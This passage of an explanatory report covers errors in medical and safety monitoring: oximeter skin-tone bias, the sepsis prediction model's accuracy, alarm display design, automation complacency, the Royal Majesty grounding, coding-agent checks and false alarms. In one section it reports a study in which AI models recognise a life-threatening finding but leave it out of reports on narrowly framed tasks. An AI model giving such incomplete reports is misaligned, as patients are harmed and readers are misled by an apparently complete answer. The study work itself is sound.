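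The NHS had told patients at home to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or lower and to go to an emergency department at 92% or lower. Martin and colleagues calculated how often each threshold would miss a true saturation of 92% or lower. With the 94% threshold, the five devices missed 1.2% to 26.9% of these cases in patients with light skin and 7.6% to 62.2% in patients with dark skin. The miss rate for dark skin was 2.3 to 7.1 times as high, depending on the device. The 92% threshold must miss at least as many cases on each device, because any reading above 94% is also above 92%. Misses with this threshold also increased with darker skin on all five devices. False alarms were less common in patients with darker skin.

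A difference of about one point can have such a large effect because many readings fall close to the threshold. Suppose the true saturation is 91%, and readings average 92% for light skin and 93% for dark skin, with a standard deviation of 2 points in both groups. About 16% of readings for light skin would then be above 94% and count as misses, compared with 31% for dark skin, nearly twice the rate.

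The study has limits. The gap may be smaller among people at home, because critically ill patients often have poor circulation in their fingers, which earlier research found makes the skin-tone bias worse. Only 16% of the blood values were 92% or lower. The results don't show how hospital oximeters perform. Two earlier clinical studies of about 400 patients each disagreed about whether skin tone affects accuracy, but both relied on subjective judgements of skin tone, so EXAKT is the stronger evidence.

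This error comes from optics and calibration, and has nothing to do with machine learning. Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, trace it to the light source. Each of the oximeter's two lights emits a band of wavelengths, typically more than 20 nanometres wide. Melanin, the pigment in skin, blocks shorter wavelengths more than longer ones, so the red light that reaches the blood has shifted towards longer wavelengths. There, blood with oxygen and blood without it absorb light more nearly alike. The software's ratio of the two colours, R, determines the reading:

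R = (pulsing share of the red light) / (pulsing share of the infrared light)

oxygen reading = C₁ − C₂ × R

The shift lowers R, which raises the reading. The manufacturer works out the constants C₁ and C₂ from volunteers, about 85% of whom usually have light skin, so the constants suit light skin best. Benner and colleagues argue that recruiting mostly dark-skinned volunteers would only move the error to people with light skin, whose readings would then be too low and cause more false alarms.

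They propose lights that each emit a single wavelength. Their model predicts that this would reduce the number of cases in which a normal reading hides a dangerously low oxygen saturation by 83% for Black patients and 65% for White patients. These percentages are less convincing than the mechanism, because they extrapolated from two groups' average errors and melanin levels to a hypothetical person with no melanin, and did not test such an oximeter on patients.

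### What the accuracy rules catch

Manufacturers usually summarise an oximeter's accuracy in one number, the accuracy root mean square. It combines the bias, or average error, with the spread of errors around that average:

accuracy root mean square = √(bias² + spread²)

An oximeter with no bias and a spread of 2.5 points scores 2.5. If its readings run 1.5 points too high with the same spread, it scores 2.9. Both scores are below the FDA draft's limit of 3. In EXAKT, this measure showed no clear pattern across skin tones, even though the miss rates differed several-fold. Martin and colleagues add that the current international standard requires observations from only 10 people and has no requirements about skin tone.

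The FDA's guidance on testing pulse oximeters dates from 2013. A 2025 draft, which would replace it, recommends tests on at least 150 healthy volunteers, with at least a quarter from each of three skin-tone bands. The difference in bias between bands should be under 1.5 points when the true saturation is above 85%, and under 3.5 points when it is between 70% and 85%. The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* page still lists the replacement as a draft. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on 2 October 2026 that the final version is among the agency's second-tier priorities for the next 12 months. The 2013 guidance therefore still stands, and even final guidance would generally not be legally binding.

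The new limits might not remove the problem either. Martin and colleagues point out that 1.5 points is at the upper end of the bias they found, so a device with large differences in missed cases could still pass. A smaller gap may be achievable. Philips (2026) reports that the accuracy of a hospital sensor cleared by the FDA in July varied by less than 0.5% between light and dark skin at saturations of 85% to 100%. But that is the company's own figure, and EXAKT shows that similar overall accuracy can hide very different miss rates.

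The draft also doesn't cover oximeters sold for general wellness, which include many of those in pharmacies and online shops, according to Healthcare Dive. In January 2026 the FDA updated its policy on wellness products. Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* explains that a wearable that estimates blood oxygen may now count as a wellness product if the manufacturer has validated it and presents the figures in a context such as sleep or exercise. The device can suggest that the wearer see a professional, but it can't describe the reading as abnormal, so the wearer may not learn how worrying it is. The FDA also revised its guidance on software that advises clinicians. The earlier version treated automation bias as one consideration in deciding whether such software was a medical device, and Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) reports that the new version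 drops this discussion.

### How a sepsis score can mislead

Machine learning adds steps at which errors can enter. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. No sensor measures it directly, so hospitals use software that combines vital signs, laboratory results and other records into a risk score. Epic, a US company that supplies electronic health records, released one such model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

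In 2021 Wong and colleagues published an independent test of the model. The area under the ROC curve was 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. Later tests varied widely, with individual results ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined studies covering more than 900,000 cases and found an area of 0.65, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites.

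Unrepresentative training data is one likely reason. A model learns patterns in the patients, testing and treatment at the hospitals that supplied its data, and those patterns may not hold elsewhere. The original model also used antibiotic orders as evidence of sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert based on that order looks accurate in the records but gives the doctor little new information.

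Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals adjust using their own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it during 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. At each one they found the score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Score needed to catch 60% | Flagged visits with sepsis | Area under the curve |
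|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 14 | 13% | 0.82 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 29 | 26% | 0.85 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 37 | 25% | 0.90 |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 35 | 20% | 0.92 |

The new version did better at every site than the old one, whose areas ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Even so, at least 74% of the visits the new version flagged did not involve sepsis. The thresholds arguably matter more to users, because they show what happens when conditions change. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, with no sign of a problem on the screen. According to Epic, as of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

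The labels used to train or test a model are another source of hidden error. Researchers need a rule to identify which past patients had sepsis. Under a common one, Sepsis-3, patients count as having had sepsis if they showed signs of organ damage around the time clinicians suspected an infection, which researchers infer from orders for cultures and antibiotics. The label therefore depends partly on what clinicians noticed. If nobody suspected the infection, the patient counts as not having had sepsis, and the model is scored as correct if it gave no alert.

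Dutta and colleagues tested how much the choice of label matters. They ran a locally trained copy of the second version of Epic's sepsis model during 198,494 hospital visits in 2024, without showing clinicians the scores, and compared the scores with three definitions of sepsis. For the same patients, the number of cases varied by a factor of about 2.5 depending on the definition. Sepsis-3 gave 5,832 cases and an area under the curve of 0.89, a definition for public health surveillance gave 3,881 and 0.85, and one based on US hospital quality reporting gave 2,366 and 0.94.

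Both teams also asked whether the model detects sepsis before clinicians do. When Dutta and colleagues kept only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis, the area under the curve for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Keeping only scores from before the first culture or antibiotic order caused no such fall. Wong and colleagues found only a small drop when they timed the scores against the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. In the cases it caught, the model was typically 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of clinicians, depending on the site. The new version seems to give some early warning, though less than its headline accuracy suggests.

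The score is easy to overtrust because it runs from 0 to 100 and looks like a percentage. Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% chance of sepsis. When they treated the scores as probabilities, the average gap between predicted and actual risk was about 5 percentage points. Because only 2.9% of visits involved sepsis, scores that were too low could hardly account for a gap that large, so the scores must often have been too high.

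Comparing the model with its rivals is hard for the same reasons. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI tools for sepsis, says that developers usually test their models on past records, and that the results depend heavily on how common sepsis was and how they defined it. A rival's higher published figure may therefore reflect an easier test. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients.

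### What a narrow question leaves out

A model can also recognise a danger but leave it out of its report because the user asked about something else. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, borrowed the idea from an experiment in which people counting basketball passes fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit. Shin wrote 64 descriptions of chest scans, each mentioning a lung nodule and a life-threatening finding, such as air trapped in the chest pressing on the heart and lungs.

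Shin gave four AI models each description under three different instructions. Asked for all significant findings, the models reported the dangerous one nearly every time. Asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the dangerous finding in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. Told to report only the nodule, none mentioned the dangerous finding. Lack of ability can't explain these omissions, because each model had reported the same danger in the same text when asked for all significant findings.

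The effect also appeared with images. Shin added a small yellow star to chest images and asked the models to count pairs of ribs. GPT-4o never mentioned the star in these answers, but nearly always did when asked to describe everything it saw.

The instructions can excuse a model for leaving out other dangers when it was told to report only the nodule, but a request for a detailed work-up doesn't forbid a warning about something else. Either way, the reader receives a competent report with no sign that anything is missing. When GPT-4o's nodule report mentions no other danger, that is almost worthless as evidence, because it only multiplies the odds of such a danger by about 0.92. Across the four models, 91% of the reports completed the work-up that Shin had asked for, so a hospital that tested the models only on nodules might not discover this problem.

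Shin then gave 24 of the scenarios to three more powerful models. GPT-5 left out the dangerous finding in every usable answer to the two narrow instructions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro left it out in at least 91% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83% to 96% of cases, and in 96% even when the instructions explicitly forbade safety warnings. A capable model can therefore be likely to report a dangerous finding, but greater capability doesn't guarantee that it will.

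A second model can help if its task is to look for omissions. Shin gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 each of GPT-4o mini's reports along with the original description, and Claude found the missing danger in all 24 scenarios. It also raised a false alert in 3 of 24 scenarios that contained no such danger. By the rule of three, 24 successes out of 24 are compatible with a miss rate of about 12%. Language models judged the answers, and real scans would be harder because the artificial descriptions stated each finding in words.

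### What the screen hides

A monitor's display can mislead even when the monitor measures and interprets correctly. An oximeter, for example, averages its readings to keep the number from jumping with every small disturbance, but this can hide a brief fall. Suppose a patient's saturation falls from 96% to 86% for 10 seconds, and the monitor shows the average of the last 20 seconds. The display will fall only to 91%, and an alarm set at 90% will not sound. Averaging over a shorter period would catch the fall but also allow more false alarms from movement.

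Data may reach the user without its quality flags. A nurse at the bedside can see a ragged pulse trace next to an oxygen reading of 94% and decide to check the clip. If the hospital's record stores only the number, a doctor who opens it the next morning has no reason to doubt the reading, and any software that uses the record can't account for the poor signal.

Some displays show what a device has been told to do as if it were what the device is doing. An infusion pump may show its set delivery rate even though a blocked tube is preventing the drug from reaching the patient. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a control-room light went out when the system signalled a relief valve to close, but the valve had stuck open. Operators took the dark light to mean that the valve was shut, and reactor coolant escaped for more than two hours.

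### One level of trust for unequal errors

Errors that affect some people more than others make it impossible to set one right level of trust for everyone. Suppose a monitor watches 10,000 patients, 10% of whom have the event it is looking for. Its specificity is 90% for everybody, but its sensitivity is 95% for the 9,000 patients in group A and 70% for the 1,000 in group B. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a silence hides an event:

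| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Events missed | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| Silences | 7,335 | 840 | 8,175 |
| Chance that a silence hides an event | 0.6% | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| Overall accuracy | 90.5% | 88.0% | 90.3% |

When the monitor gives no alarm, it is nearly six times as likely to have missed an event in group B as in the other group. Group B has a tenth of the patients but 40% of the missed events. The accuracy figures don't show this difference because they are similar for both groups.

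The difference can change which patients the nurse should check. If missing an event is as bad as making 100 checks, and a check always finds an event when there is one, she should check any patient whose chance of an event is above 1%. The average chance among all silent patients is just below 1%, so a nurse who knew only the average would check none of them. If she checked only the silent patients in group B, 840 checks would find 30 events, and missing those events would be as bad as making 3,000 checks.

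The sepsis results contain a similar gap. Most of the visits Dutta and colleagues studied ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and few of those patients had sepsis. The area under the curve was 0.89 across all visits but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, who accounted for most of the sepsis cases. A ward doctor who trusts the model because of the 0.89 figure is relying partly on its success with patients who were never admitted.

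Setting a different alarm threshold for each group could fix only part of the problem found in EXAKT. It could offset the higher readings in patients with darker skin, but the oximeters also tended to be worse at distinguishing low from adequate saturation in these patients, which no threshold can fix. Martin and colleagues concluded that their results couldn't support one clinical rule for all devices, because the error depends on the oximeter model and the saturation as well as on skin tone. They advise clinicians to give more weight to trends than to single readings, particularly for patients with darker skin. A trend removes any error that stays constant, but the five oximeters overestimated low values and underestimated high ones, so a real fall in oxygen would tend to look smaller than it was.

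## Why do people stop checking a system that is usually right?

Many errors leave a monitor's display looking normal, so a user can find them only by checking. But people tend to check less the longer a system works well. Experiments since the early 1990s have measured how much they miss as a result. Researchers still disagree about whether people check less because their attention is limited, because they trust the system too much, or because checking less is sometimes a sensible use of their time.

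### What the early experiments found

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 people in all, using a flight simulation on a desktop computer. Participants steered by hand, managed the fuel, and oversaw an automated routine that looked for malfunctions. When the routine missed one, they had to catch it themselves. The share of malfunctions it caught stayed at about 88% for some participants and about 56% for others, and for the rest it switched between the two levels every ten minutes.

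After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability detected about 33% of its failures, compared with 82% when its reliability kept changing. When overseeing the automation was the only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, whatever its reliability. They were therefore able to see the failures, but often missed them when they also had to fly the plane. Because automation that misses 44% of malfunctions can hardly be called "usually right", constant reliability also seems to have mattered in itself.

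In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) studied both omission and commission errors by having 80 students fly a simulated aircraft with or without an aid that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, while the other instruments were always right. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it noticed the event only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the instruments in front of them contradicted it.

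Professionals make the same errors. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment in which pilots faced a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% did so. With a traditional checklist, 25% made that mistake. In a 2017 experiment, 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated system. In the simpler cases, wrong advice from the software increased omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8%, compared with no advice.

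### How attention moves elsewhere

The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, by Parasuraman and Manzey, explains both kinds of error mainly through attention. A nurse with six patients has drugs to prepare, a dressing to change and a relative to call. These tasks won't get done without her, but a working monitor runs by itself, so it gets whatever attention she has left.

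Experience then reinforces the habit. If the monitor develops a hidden fault once in 1,000 hours, skipping an hourly check saves the nurse a minute every time and does no harm in the other 999, so the checks come to seem unnecessary.

People can also look at contrary evidence without taking it in. The nurse may glance at the patient's chest while thinking about the drug chart and not notice how slowly he is breathing. Counting her glances would therefore overstate how well she checked. This lapse helps explain how someone can make a commission error with the correct instrument in full view.

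The review found complacency and automation bias in both experts and novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, which also affected teams. Results on experience are mixed. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which wrong advice made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, and the less experienced were more likely to follow it. But in a 1998 study, experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones. Experts are better at judging evidence, but they may also have spent years watching the automation work correctly.

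People may stop checking a system even when they have no other tasks. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) cites an earlier review that found automation bias among people doing a single task. The review linked the bias more closely to mental load than to the number of tasks, and found that people were more likely to trust a system too much when its output was hard to verify. The 1993 experiment is consistent with this if its participants could easily recognise the failures once they looked. A doctor reading a difficult scan may have nothing else to do and still find it hard to tell whether the software is wrong.

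People can also lose the ability to check. In *Ironies of automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to supervise it and take over when it fails. Supervisors get little practice, yet they need more skill than before when they step in, because the situation is usually abnormal. Lost skill also makes checking less worthwhile. For example, a nurse who rarely counts breaths herself will miss more real events when she does.

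### When is it reasonable not to check?

In *Attention and complacency* (2000), Moray and Inagaki objected to researchers inferring complacency from missed failures. Misses alone can't show that an operator looked less often than she should have, because even an ideal monitor misses some failures. If a fault shows on a gauge for 10 seconds and an operator with other duties looks every 30 seconds, she will catch only one fault in three, which is about the detection rate of the constant-reliability participants in 1993.

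A simple model shows how often to look. Suppose silent faults occur at a rate of λ per hour, each hour that a fault goes unnoticed has a loss of h, and each check has a loss of k and always finds the fault. With a check every T hours, a fault goes unnoticed for T/2 hours on average, and the loss per hour is:

k/T + λhT/2

This is smallest when:

T = √(2k/(λh))

If a fault occurs once in 1,000 hours, and an hour with an unnoticed fault is as bad as 20 checks, the best interval between checks is 10 hours. If faults become 100 times rarer, the best interval rises to 100 hours, which means a tenth as many checks. People should therefore check a reliable system less, as Moray and Inagaki say, but the number of checks should fall more slowly than the number of faults. The rule for checking single alerts and silences also leaves most silences unchecked.

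The results of the 1999 experiment are also less damning than they look, because the detection rates of 59% with an aid and 97% without one cover only events that the aid missed. If users respond to every event the aid reports and notice 59% of the rest, an aid that catches 95% of events brings total detection to about 98%, slightly better than the 97% without an aid. An aid breaks even if it catches about 93% of events. The benefit will be smaller if people check even less as the aid improves.

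Supporters of the complacency account can reasonably reply that if people simply matched their checking to the risk, those whose automation consistently missed 44% of malfunctions should have watched it most closely. Yet Parasuraman and colleagues found that people were worse at detecting malfunctions when the automation's reliability was constant than when it changed, with an average of 28% missed by the automation. Changing reliability might give people a reason to look more often, since a good spell may end, but it's hard to see why someone should stop watching automation that keeps failing.

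Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) measured checking directly. Participants ran a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. The experimenters knew which readings would confirm or refute each diagnosis, and participants tended to look at fewer of them than they needed. This is better evidence of insufficient checking than missed faults are, although verifying every diagnosis completely may take more effort than it is worth.

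Moray and Inagaki's objection therefore succeeds against any study that counts only misses. It explains commission errors less well, because a pilot who can see an instrument that contradicts the system needs almost no extra time to use it. It also depends on the user knowing how often the system fails, which a few hundred uneventful uses can't establish. Finally, skipping a check may be rational for the person who would have to make it but wrong for everyone else, as when a nurse saves a minute and the patient bears the consequences of a miss.

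### How the Royal Majesty ran aground

On the cruise ship Royal Majesty, checking took little effort and a mistake could have serious consequences. The ship left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board, and ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island the next evening. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage, mostly from testimony, in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

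The ship's GPS receiver calculated the ship's position from satellite signals and sent it to an autopilot, which steered along a programmed track. About 52 minutes after departure, the antenna cable had separated enough for the receiver to lose the signal, according to an NTSB letter (1997). The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading alone. The estimate left out the wind and sea pushing the ship west-southwest, so the autopilot did not correct for them. The radar map used the same estimate, so it showed the ship on its track. The drift lasted more than 30 hours, longer than the 24 that Lee and See report, and the error grew to 17 nautical miles.

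The receiver did signal the change, by chirping for one second and then displaying "DR" and "SOL" on a screen about three inches high. It also marked its data as invalid, but nobody had programmed the autopilot to detect this. A switch could have set off an external alarm, but no alarm was connected. The autopilot's manufacturer said it had never learned that the receiver would fall back on dead reckoning. All the watch officers testified that they knew what the letters meant but had not seen them during their watches.

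The ship had a second position receiver, Loran-C, which used radio stations on land. The autopilot received both positions but used only one. Soon after departure, the navigator found the two positions within about a mile of each other, and he expected them to agree to within about 500 metres near the US coast. The officers plotted the ship's position every hour from GPS. The chief officer testified that he compared the two receivers at 5 and 6 pm on the second day and found the Loran-C position about a mile southeast of the GPS position. His account is hard to believe, because the ship was probably more than ten miles from its GPS position by then, and in a different direction.

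Several other signs followed that evening:

| Time | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 7.20 pm | A radar target passed where the officers expected the first buoy, but glare hid it from view | The chief officer took it for the buoy and told the captain that the ship had passed it |
| About 8.30 pm | Lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights | The second officer acknowledged the reports and took no action |
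| By 9.45 pm | The second officer had not seen the next buoy | He told the captain that he had |
| After 10.10 pm | A lookout reported blue and white water ahead | The second officer acknowledged the report and took no action |
| 10.20 pm | The ship veered sharply | The second officer took over the steering; the ship ran aground five minutes later |

The red lights were probably on radio towers on Nantucket, which ships on the correct route can't normally see. The second officer said he had reported the missing buoy as seen because he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and he supposed the radar might have failed to show it. A depth alarm might also have warned him, but Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* reports that the crew had left it set to zero metres, so it could not sound over the shoals.

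The captain did check the ship's progress several times, telephoning or visiting the bridge, asking about the buoys, and looking at the plotted positions and the radar map. He did not consult Loran-C, because his officers had reported the buoys and the map showed the ship on track. The reports and the map both depended on the GPS receiver, although they seemed to be separate sources, so every check he made repeated the same error. The chief officer had identified the first buoy partly from the GPS position, and the second officer had reported the next one because of that position.

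Skipping the check can't be defended as a rational way to save effort, because the officers were already plotting a position every hour and reading Loran-C at the same time would have taken little extra work. The ship drifted about half a mile an hour on average, so even a comparison every six hours would have shown a gap of about three miles. The lookouts also reported the lights to the second officer, so he didn't have to look for them himself.

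The NTSB named overreliance on automation as part of the probable cause, along with the second officer's failure to act on the signs, inadequate training by the cruise line, and deficiencies in the equipment and procedures. Inexperience alone can't explain the accident. The second officer had joined the company only a month before, but the chief officer had spent 30 of the previous 36 months on the ship's bridge. Some signs are easier to recognise in hindsight, since a yellow light at sea means little until someone knows that the ship is in the wrong place. But the officers had been waiting for the buoy, so they could have recognised its absence as a sign at the time.

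### Mental shortcut or over-trust?

Jovchevski and colleagues identify two explanations of automation bias. Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues described it as a mental shortcut in which people save effort by following the automated output instead of looking for other evidence. Other researchers attribute it to over-trust. The shortcut explanation mainly covers people who never look for other evidence, whereas over-trust can lead someone to follow a machine even after looking at evidence against it.

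Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which the user doesn't consult accessible evidence, from strong automation bias, in which the user considers the evidence and follows the machine anyway. They regard the weak form as negligence when the stakes are high, and object to the strong form because it interferes with users' autonomy and their duty to exercise judgement. Both forms count as bias only if the user could reasonably have reached the evidence, so a nurse whose workload left no time to check would not count as biased.

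In an experiment cited as an example of strong bias, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images with and without AI help. In the 560 estimates made with AI help, the experts gave up their own assessment for a conflicting AI recommendation 67 times. This improved 29 estimates and made 38 worse. Jovchevski and colleagues count those 38, about 7% of the 560, as automation bias.

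A reviewer objected that an expert who is unsure may be right to defer to the AI. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that self-confidence plays no part in whether trust is calibrated, and that one can judge calibration by whether decisions turn out correct. This answer seems to overlook that someone who defers to a tool that is right more often than she is will still sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. Counting only those cases as bias repeats the mistake that Moray and Inagaki criticised, because even ideal use of the tool would produce some of them. To find bias, a study must compare every decision to defer with what the user had reason to believe at the time.

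Their example of a loan officer is more convincing. He thinks an applicant with irregular income is probably creditworthy, but isn't confident. An AI system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data contain too few people with such incomes, but he defers to it because it has generally done well. His mistake is relying on the system's average record when he has a specific reason to doubt this output, and it is a mistake regardless of how the loan turns out.

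An experiment also supports the idea of strong bias. In a 2024 trust game that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, participants first used another player's record to judge how likely that player was to cooperate. Among those who thought cooperation very unlikely, 6% of the control group cooperated anyway, compared with 44% of those who received advice to cooperate labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect. People can evidently set aside their own assessment because advice is labelled as an AI's, though a game with strangers is very different from work on a hospital ward.

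The two explanations probably apply in different conditions. Skitka and colleagues found that belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted compliance when information contradicting the computer was easy to see. When that information was harder to find, vigilance and effort mattered more. Romeo and Conti, who reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants, also reject a single cause. Besides trust and attention, they cite professional expertise, knowledge of AI, and the effort needed to verify its output. But they treat complacency and automation bias as the same thing and exclude conference papers, where much AI research appears, so their review can't settle the dispute.

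It can be hard to tell which explanation fits a real case. The captain of the Royal Majesty never consulted Loran-C, which looks like weak bias. The second officer heard about the lights but kept relying on the GPS, which looks like strong bias. But if he acknowledged the lookouts without taking in what they said, he failed to pay attention and never weighed the evidence.

### Checks that miss the fault

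Recent work on AI agents, which carry out whole tasks for a user, suggests that poor checks can be a bigger problem than too few checks. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to each complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. An automatic test then checked the agent's code. The code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that the test caught in two, and had a silent fault that the test missed in two. Participants knew that the test covered only basic functions. Like an alarm that hasn't sounded, a pass could mean that nothing was wrong or that the test had missed the problem.

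Participants fixed the silent fault in only 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results. They were very confident even when they failed, giving themselves 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where the fault remained. Yet in 65 of the 71 tasks they had done some checking beyond the required test. Dissanayake and colleagues traced where these efforts stopped:

| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| All tasks with a silent fault | 71 |
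| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two faults in less targeted ways. Most failures came at the start, when people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. In one task, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example might not have revealed this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero. In five tasks, participants produced evidence of the fault but did not recognise it, much as the 2010 review describes people looking without taking in what they see.

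Knowing what to check depended on programming skill. Beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced ones 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. In interviews before the experiment, one of 12 regular AI users said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI now wrote everything. Bainbridge was concerned about this loss of skill, but we can't tell from one person's impression how common it is.

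A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a task that had failed the test, but 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. This would fit the idea that each success reinforces not checking, but the second figure comes from only six people. The tasks also varied widely in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%.

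Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent faults before seeing how their first three solutions had turned out and 18 of 35 afterwards, although they checked about as often. After this feedback, more of their checks targeted the right risk, and they were better at recognising what the results meant. The improvement is compatible with the 2010 finding about simple practice, because these participants had learned of their own mistakes, which users of a monitor seldom do. It may also be larger than feedback would produce elsewhere. One participant said the feedback had led them to suspect a trap in the questions, and people have less reason to expect one in ordinary work.

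## What do frequent false alarms do to people's responses?

When a system keeps raising false alarms, people may respond to its alerts slowly or not at all, and so miss a true one. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. It differs from people's tendency to check a system less when it seems to work well. The cry-wolf effect appears clearly in experiments but is harder to find among air traffic controllers and hospital staff. People can also cause harm by acting on a false alarm, as has happened in some US schools.

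### Do people treat alerts and silences separately?

False alarms should reduce compliance with alerts, and misses should reduce reliance on silence, because each makes that signal less believable. An ideal user would adjust the two separately. Suppose the breathing monitor described earlier starts to raise false alarms in 5% of uneventful hours instead of 1%. The share of its alerts that are true falls from 8.7% to 1.9%, but an event goes undetected in only about one in 19,000 silent hours, compared with one in 20,000 before. The nurse has much less reason to believe an alert, but hardly any more reason to check a silent monitor.

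Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people make this distinction. Thirty-two students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read, and pressed a key if the gauge left its safe range. A failure occurred in half of the 80 trials. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were right in 60% of trials. These two groups knew in advance which kind of error to expect. After each trial, a green or red flash showed participants whether they had responded correctly.

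| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures the aid reported | – | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| False alarms in trials without a failure | – | 0 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Average response time, all failures | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Average response time after a true alert | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Ability to tell failures from normal readings (higher is better) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

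The aid with false alarms made people respond about four times slower than the perfect aid did, apparently because they checked the gauge first. The aid that missed failures didn't slow people's responses when it did sound. People using the aid with false alarms still responded to 93% of its true alerts, but they also accepted 35% of its false ones. Overall, they distinguished failures from normal readings less well than people with no aid, although they could have matched that group by ignoring the aid.

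False alarms also made people rely less on the aid's silence as a sign that nothing had failed. The aid reported every failure, so people didn't need to watch the gauge while it was silent, but they still did worse at joystick tracking during those periods than the group with no aid. This conflicts with the finding in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* that false alarms affected only compliance. Some other experiments found that misses also reduce compliance a little, so the effects of false alarms and misses probably overlap in part.

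Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms affect both habits because they are so noticeable. A false alarm interrupts people, who can immediately see that it was wrong, whereas a miss may go unnoticed. Users may then judge the whole system to be bad without asking which of its outputs are at fault. The design of the experiment may also have contributed. The aid sounded in 72 of 80 trials, always within 12 seconds of the start, and an alert raised the chance of a failure only from 50% to 56%. People who expect to have to check an alert within seconds might sensibly look at the gauge before it sounds. Dixon and colleagues considered this explanation but thought the slow responses counted against it.

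They concluded that false alarms do more damage than misses. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found otherwise for alerts that warn pilots of nearby aircraft. An alert that produced four false alarms for every miss improved performance, and misses did more harm than false alarms. Which error is worse seems to depend on the task, which is consistent with the earlier rule for setting thresholds.

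### How firm is the 70% figure?

In 2007 Wickens and Dixon combined 16 studies to estimate how reliable an aid must be before it helps. They scored 35 comparisons between people with and without an aid as positive if the aid significantly improved performance, negative if it made performance worse, and zero if there was no significant difference. A line fitted through the scores crossed zero at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%. Many people have taken this to mean that an aid less than 70% reliable is worse than none.

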